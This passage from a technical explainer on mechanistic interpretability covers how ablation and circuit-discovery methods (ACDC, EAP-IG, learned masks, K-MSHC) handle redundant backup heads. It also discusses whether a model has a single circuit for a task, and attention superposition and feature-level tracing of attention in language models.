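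Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched again in this way for connections between components. They used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. In each of four models, they looked for the smallest set of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. The set contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models.

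They then removed this circuit, repeated the search on what was left, and found no working replacement. They also tried removing only the 20 highest-scoring connections. The table shows what share of the difference between the prompts remained, or what share the search could restore.

| Model | Whole model without the top 20 | Best circuit found without the top 20 | Best circuit found without the full original circuit |
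|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.007% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

The top 20 connections are unusually important, since removing 20 others did far less harm. In each model, Punzo and colleagues tested 100 random sets of 20 from the next-highest ranks, and removing even the most damaging set left about 75% of the difference.

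Punzo and colleagues conclude that their method can find no strong, compact backup circuit. They do not rule out a backup that appears with another objective or dataset, or one that needs a much larger set of connections.

The second search adds less evidence than it seems to. Once the top 20 connections were removed, the whole remaining model retained at most 5.6% of the difference, so a smaller circuit inside it was unlikely to retain much more. One of the highest-scoring connections carries the input to the first MLP. If several parallel circuits depend on a connection like this, removing it disables all of them, and the search finds no backup even though the later parts are redundant.

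The same would happen in an induction circuit if a researcher removed the previous-token heads along with the shortlist, because any backup induction heads would lose the information they need for matching. To find these backup heads, the researcher should remove only the shortlisted induction heads.

### Check 5: change the ablation and the text

The final check repeats the earlier ones with another ablation type and another dataset. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B in 2026 shows why the ablation type matters. It looked for the heads behind a feature in layer 12 that responds when a token occurs for the second time. Removing each of these heads changed the feature's activity as follows:

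| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero-ablating head 3 causes a large drop in the feature's activity, which makes the head look like the feature's main source. Mean-ablating it doesn't reduce the activity at all, so the large drop may be partly an artefact of zero ablation.

The mean ablation isn't a reliable test either, because its averages came from prompts that all contained a repeated token and so may have kept the information that the feature detects. Averages from prompts without repeated tokens would test head 3 better.

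Changing the type of ablation can also reorder a ranking without changing the top head. Jain and colleagues' figures for six heads in layer 22 imply that L22H1 has the largest effect on warmth-driven agreement under both zero and mean ablation, but that L22H11 ranks second under zero ablation and fourth under mean ablation.

Mean ablation isn't always practical. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation on models that write out long chains of reasoning. In its early tests, the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms performance least, which reduces the damage caused by an unsuitable replacement value.

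Testing on different text can strengthen a result. In OLMoE, removing Xu's four induction heads did 1.4 times as much damage as the random control on synthetic sequences. On ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared, the ratio was 7.5. The four heads therefore look more specific to copying on real text than on the sequences used to find them.

A circuit can fail on inputs that the full model handles well. Punzo and colleagues tested their circuits with different sentences and with names in place of common nouns. The full models still chose correctly 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time.

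Results that agree across ablation types and datasets are unlikely to come from one odd replacement value or one kind of prompt. They could still all be incomplete in the same way, because every type of ablation leaves the same unlisted backup heads in place.

### Reading the five checks together

The results below are invented. Suppose a researcher studies a model with 256 heads, shortlists the eight with the highest induction scores, and measures copying by the induction gain on random tokens. Unless stated otherwise, the researcher ablates a head by replacing its output with its mean output on text without repeats.

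| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove the eight | 35% of the gain destroyed, against at most 6% in 99 matched random sets |
| 2. Keep only the eight | 3% of the gain remains, or 41% if the five strongest previous-token heads also stay |
| 3. Vary K | 35% destroyed at K = 8, 38% at 16, 41% at 24, 84% at 32 and 86% at 48 |
| 4. Remove the eight and score again | Two heads in later layers, ranked 27th and 30th, rise from 0.12 to 0.55 |
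| 5. Change the ablation | With resample ablation, 31% destroyed at K = 8 and 80% at 32 |
| 5. Change the text | On repeated passages of ordinary text, 14% destroyed at K = 8 and 37% at 32 |

The first check gives $p = 1/100$, so the eight heads clearly matter. But 65% of the gain remains without them, and the researcher can't tell from this alone whether that 65% comes from backups, from other heads that were already copying, or from the MLPs.

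The low result in the second check, 3%, comes mostly from removing the previous-token heads. With those restored, the eight heads can support a fair amount of copying, but still much less than the full model. Some components they depend on, or some of the heads that work alongside them, must therefore be missing.

The third and fourth checks point to the same two heads, ranked 27th and 30th. The damage jumps between K = 24 and K = 32, and these two heads begin to look like induction heads once the original eight are removed. The researcher can test the two directly by removing them with and without the eight. Suppose removing the two alone destroys 2% of the gain, while removing all ten destroys 77%. The separate effects of removing the two and the eight add up to only 37%, so the two heads are probably backups, and they explain most of the jump.

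Resample ablation gives similar results, so the jump probably does not come from the replacement values. On ordinary text, however, most of the gain remains when 32 heads are removed. The researcher could report that ten heads, working with previous-token heads, account for most of the model's copying of random tokens. To extend that claim to ordinary text, the researcher would need to run a new search there, because the heads that do most of the copying in real passages may not be on the list.

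## Methods that choose sets of heads or change the unit

The checks above can show that a shortlist is missing heads, but finding those heads means searching over sets, and there are far too many to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 481,008,528 sets of five. Aghilar and colleagues took about 21 minutes to run 1,024 combinations of heads. At that speed, testing every pair would take three and a half hours, and testing every set of five would take almost 19 years.

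Every practical method therefore approximates. Most also choose edges instead of heads. An edge connects a component to a later one that reads its output. Choosing edges lets a researcher keep an induction head's input from a previous-token head and drop its other inputs, but it makes the search larger. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching*.

### Removing edges one at a time

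ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a method from 2023, is a greedy search:

1. Start with the whole model and work backwards from the output.
2. At each component, replace the signal on one incoming edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the KL divergence grows by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
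4. Go on to the next edge.

As in the OR gate, this search keeps only one of two redundant heads, and which one depends on the order of the search.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of the heads matters by shuffling it within each layer while holding $\tau$ fixed, using the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

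ACDC can still find circuits that work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used it to study copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. In the four larger models, the circuits contained about 3% to 12% of the edges and kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases across the five models. Extracting all the circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited the number of searches.

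### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with a gradient. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the estimate for an edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the last term is the slope of the performance measure $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. If the output changes by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. Scoring every edge takes a few passes through the model.

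As the OR gate showed, this estimate misses both of two redundant heads when the slope at the clean prompt is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Suppose the two heads' outputs rise steadily from 0 to 1 along that path, so their sum $x$ rises from 0 to 2. The OR function has a slope of 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5. EAP-IG therefore gives each head a score of 0.5 and finds both. It also gives each head 0.5 in the AND gate, so the scores don't show whether one head is enough or both are needed.

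Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on the copying task. The table gives average accuracy on the kind of text used to find each circuit.

| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times the edges) |
| Pythia 410M | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia 1B | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

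Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that EAP-IG scores edges independently and keeps the top $k$, which can leave fragments that don't connect. For example, an edge from a previous-token head to an induction head is useless if the circuit leaves out the edge from the induction head to the output. But they also note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on the MIB benchmark.

### Learning which edges to keep

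A third approach adjusts all the edges together. Each edge $e$ gets a number $l_e$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability of belonging to the circuit. Gradient descent then changes these numbers while leaving the model's weights alone. DiscoGP, the method that Chen, Jin and colleagues build on, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}$$

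where $E$ is the set of all edges. The first term is large if the circuit alone fails at the task. The middle term is a penalty on size, and the last is large if the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit.

With only the first two terms, the method keeps just one of two redundant heads. The completeness term favors keeping both, but whether the method does so depends on the weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$, which the researcher must choose.

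These methods can give different results, so it helps to run more than one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes ACDC, several gradient methods and a learned mask so that researchers can compare the circuits each method finds for the same task.

### Requiring any K heads to be enough

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, search for heads directly. They want the smallest set $H$ such that the model does poorly without it, but restoring any $K$ of its heads brings the score back to at least

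$$U = S(B) + \varepsilon\,\bigl(S(M) - S(B)\bigr)$$

Here $S(M)$ is the full model's score, $S(B)$ is the score with all the candidate heads removed, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much of the difference must return. Their formal definition leaves out the condition that the model does poorly without $H$. Without that condition, any $K$ heads would qualify, since restoring all of them gives back the full model.

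The search has two stages:

1. Remove all the heads in five neighbouring layers, move this window through the model, and keep the quarter of layers that matter most. Their heads are the candidates.
2. Remove all the candidates, then restore random halves of them, trying ten different halves. If the worst one falls short of $U$, discard its heads and draw again. If even the worst one reaches $U$, restore half as many heads next time, and continue down to sets of $K$.

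This procedure favours redundant heads, since a set works if it contains any one of them. It handles heads in series poorly, because a random set with an induction head but no previous-token head would fail, and the search could then discard the induction head.

Chowdhary and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-9B with $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They scored the model by how well a simple classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final-layer output. For checking arithmetic, the score was 0.99 with all heads and 0.55 without the heads in the selected layers, which puts $U$ at 0.66. Ten heads could therefore count as sufficient while recovering only a quarter of the lost score. The selected heads varied across 20 runs, which Chowdhary and colleagues take as a sign that several different sets may serve the same function.

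### Combining noising and denoising

Noising can miss redundant heads, and denoising can miss heads that need each other. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and add the results. In their toy gates, the output changes by these amounts when a researcher noises or denoises the first head alone:

| Gate | Noising | Denoising | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 |

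The sum is above zero for every gate, so a low enough threshold keeps all the heads. The combination works with existing methods but takes roughly twice the computation. For ACDC, Chen and colleagues add the two changes in KL divergence and compare the total with $\tau$. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For learned masks, they train two masks separately and average them, because training on both goals at once can make the gradients interfere.

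Noising and denoising together can also label the edges. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The labels depend on the two circuits having similar sizes. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, for example, it misses some ADDER edges, which then look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, which worked acceptably in their tests but is still an assumption.

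They tested the combination on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as one would expect if the combined circuit contained more of the backups. Combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 1,000 edges on the name-completion task, two circuits differed on average by about 22 fewer edges for ACDC and about 90 fewer for the learned mask.

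When run alone, however, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as faithfully as the noising circuits did. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better. But faithfulness is the wrong test for this improvement, because a circuit can be faithful with only one of two redundant heads.

### A causal score still needs a cut

Several of these methods use a top-K cut much like the one for an induction shortlist. EAP and EAP-IG keep the $k$ edges with the highest scores. K-MSHC starts by keeping a quarter of the layers, which excludes every head in the other layers from the circuit. ACDC and learned masks have no fixed $k$, but $\tau$ and the size penalty, respectively, control the size of the circuit. In tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues, moving $\tau$ to the next value tested changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

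A causal score is still a better basis for the cut because it can select a previous-token head or an MLP, which no induction score would, and exclude a head that attends to the right token without affecting the answer. But a ranking by individual effect places redundant components lower. In the table above, an ADDER head has twice the combined score of an OR head, so a strict cut removes the OR head first. Chen and colleagues found that even with noising and denoising combined, EAP and the learned mask returned far fewer OR edges than ADDER edges, while ACDC, which does not rank edges, returned similar numbers of each.

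### Whether there is one circuit to find

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that a model has many circuits that would each pass the tests. If so, a better search may not solve the problem. They used DiscoGP to find a circuit for the name-completion task, then searched again with an extra penalty on every edge in the first circuit. They ran each circuit with all other edges set to zero, which is a stricter test than filling those edges with signals from a corrupted prompt.

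| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. On other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing, so B is not simply a backup that takes over when A is gone. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the model interferes with it.

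Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. With the penalty on overlap, the circuits had 929 edges on average and 11 in common. Twenty random circuits, each with about 3% of the edges, would almost certainly have none in common, so the overlap is far more than chance would produce, although the paper calls it negligible. Keeping only these 11 edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time. So the circuits do seem to have a common core on the task as a whole.

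They reduced this core to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. These edges alone gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. This may be because L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of words it attends to. With no edge to guide its attention, the head probably attends about evenly to all the earlier words. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's logit more. In the intact model, L10H7 mostly lowers the right name's logit, so the three-edge circuit may get the right answer in a way that the full model does not.

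More generally, a subgraph that can do the task alone is not necessarily one the model relies on, especially when the test is only whether one name scores higher than another. The theoretical argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has the same limit. It treats the output as a sum of contributions from edges and shows that, with so many possible subsets of edges, some very different ones will have nearly equal sums and give the same answers. This proves that alternative subgraphs exist, but not that each is a separate mechanism.

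A stricter target made the circuits more alike. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when a learned mask only had to get the name right, and 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. Chen, Jin and colleagues think the extra agreement comes from edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. It could also mean that the stricter target rules out shortcuts like the three-edge circuit.

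### Different edges, the same copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a less radical explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for copying words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and for a mixture of all four. They repeated each search three times with new words. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and two circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and hardly any from word frequency.

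The circuits were nevertheless interchangeable. Circuits found with one set of words worked just as well on another set from the same band. Edges found for only one band improved copying in the other bands almost as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the core of edges found in all five conditions was less accurate than the full circuit, but including every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of that gap.

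To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these models, the circuits for copying and for answering from memory differed in both structure and function.

These results support using induction scores more than the low overlap suggests, because the searches found largely the same copying heads even though many of the edges differed. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the last word to the answer belonged to the core found in all five conditions. Previous-token heads were also overrepresented in that core.

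For the same reason, it matters whether a test keeps whole components or single edges. In Pythia 1.4B, the strict core copied correctly only about 12% of the time when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept just its edges. When they kept every outgoing edge from the same components, accuracy rose by 85 points. They regard this rise as inflation, which is correct if the claim is about how the heads connect. Testing whole heads is reasonable for a claim about which heads matter, as long as the researcher doesn't present the result as evidence of how they connect.

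They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five points. However, the circuits depended on the type of ablation. Setting the other edges to zero reduced accuracy in the three largest models almost to chance.

### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can be stable and still provide little information about a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components (heads and MLPs) with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half the prompts. They then repeated the procedure with individual neurons.

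They tested specificity by comparing the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The first column gives medians. Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed with nearly every prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features behaved much like neuron circuits.

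The result for larger components may reflect the role of MLPs more than that of heads. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, only 26 of them MLPs, so a circuit of about 23 components would contain most of the model's MLPs. Removing them would damage performance on almost any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were heads.

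A shortlist of induction heads could be much more specific to copying. Removing Wang's top five heads from GPT-2 small eliminated most of the copying but barely affected the model's performance on ordinary text. Li and Subramani's comparison is still worth adding to an ablation study, because a comparison with matched random heads can't distinguish heads that matter for copying in particular from heads that matter for everything the model does.

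The circuits also depended on the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### When a head has several jobs

All the searches for heads assume that a head is a sensible unit to keep or remove. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does at least three unrelated things:

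- **Line width.** It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model work out how long the current line is.
- **Years.** The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1".
- **Long words.** The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

Earlier work identified only the first job because it studied the head on line breaks. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is good evidence that the behaviours are distinct. But the attention patterns didn't reveal the exact rule the head follows for year numbers. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

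Ablating this head would disrupt all three behaviours. If the model became worse at reading dates, it would be wrong to conclude that the head is specialised for dates. A search over sets of heads can't separate the behaviours either, because it can only keep or remove the whole head.

A head with varied examples can still have a single function. Another head in the same model helps to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow dialogue. In all three cases, it seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

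### When a job has several heads

The opposite problem arises if one behaviour is spread over many heads. Suppose 20 heads each put 5% of their attention on the token to copy, and all write the same information from it. Together they copy as much as one such head with its full attention there, but each has an induction score of only 0.05. If these heads also take part in other behaviours, the model can have more attention behaviours than heads, which is called attention superposition. Researchers would like to recover units called attention features, each with one rule for where to attend and what to move.

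Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs of this in an 18-layer model, as described in *Progress on Attention*, an informal research update from Anthropic. They trained a multi-token transcoder, which imitates an attention layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature moves information using its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns.

They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A separate experiment suggested that features can span layers. A single set of features for the heads in layers 4 and 10 matched the accuracy of two separate sets with about half as many active features.

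This evidence is indirect, because combining heads would also give a more compact description if several heads carried overlapping information for different purposes. Jermyn and colleagues treated the comparison with single-head features as moderate evidence for attention superposition. In HeadVis, published later by a team that included some of the same researchers, Luger and colleagues say they suspect attention superposition occurs but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They would want a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

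The transcoder results support the usual choice of heads for induction. The features that clearly performed induction relied mainly on heads the researchers already knew as induction heads, and several of these features often used almost the same mixture of heads.

### Replacing the attention layer

If heads are the wrong units, one solution is to replace a layer with a larger number of simpler parts. Jermyn and colleagues first trained a layer with many narrow heads to imitate the original. Some new heads performed induction or another recognisable job, but the results were messy and the team couldn't resolve the training problems.

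Other replacements keep more of the original model, and they differ in how they treat attention patterns:

| Method | Where the attention patterns come from |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | The original heads, before the method is applied |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the original heads for each feature |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New patterns, which groups of features share |

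The last method comes from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). In all three methods, a feature can write along only one direction in the residual stream, which makes it easier to interpret. But copying needs many directions, because a head may have to copy any word. Luger and colleagues warn that these methods therefore split a single copying behaviour into many features.

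The first two methods also take the original attention patterns as given. They can show that a feature moves "Sally" from one place to another, but not why the model attended to "Sally". Jermyn and colleagues considered this the main unsolved problem. When they tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key features, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. Some of these features were quite specific, such as one for surnames and another for syllables within words that start with a C or K. But the rebuilt patterns did not match the originals closely enough.

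### Explaining why a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the original heads but explain their attention in terms of features. If the residual stream at the current position is roughly a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and at an earlier position a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, then

$$\text{attention score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

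plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term shows how much one pair of features adds to the score before the softmax. A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to moving one feature to another position.

They applied this to a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. With "Aunt Mary Sue" and a final "Aunt Mary", the exact match between "Mary" and the word after "Mary" contributed separately from the looser match between names of aunts and uncles, and a single induction score would not distinguish the two.

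To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the heads that contributed most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on about 3% to 10% of the heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that some later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop. If so, a list of the heads active on the intact prompt would miss some heads that can continue the copying.

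The method takes a lot of work because it needs trained features for every layer and a person has to examine the important pairs on each prompt. HeadVis does similar calculations with a set of 10 million features. The method explains only the attention score, but the weight a position gets also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. On some prompts, they can't see the step they want to explain because the features fail to capture part of the residual stream.
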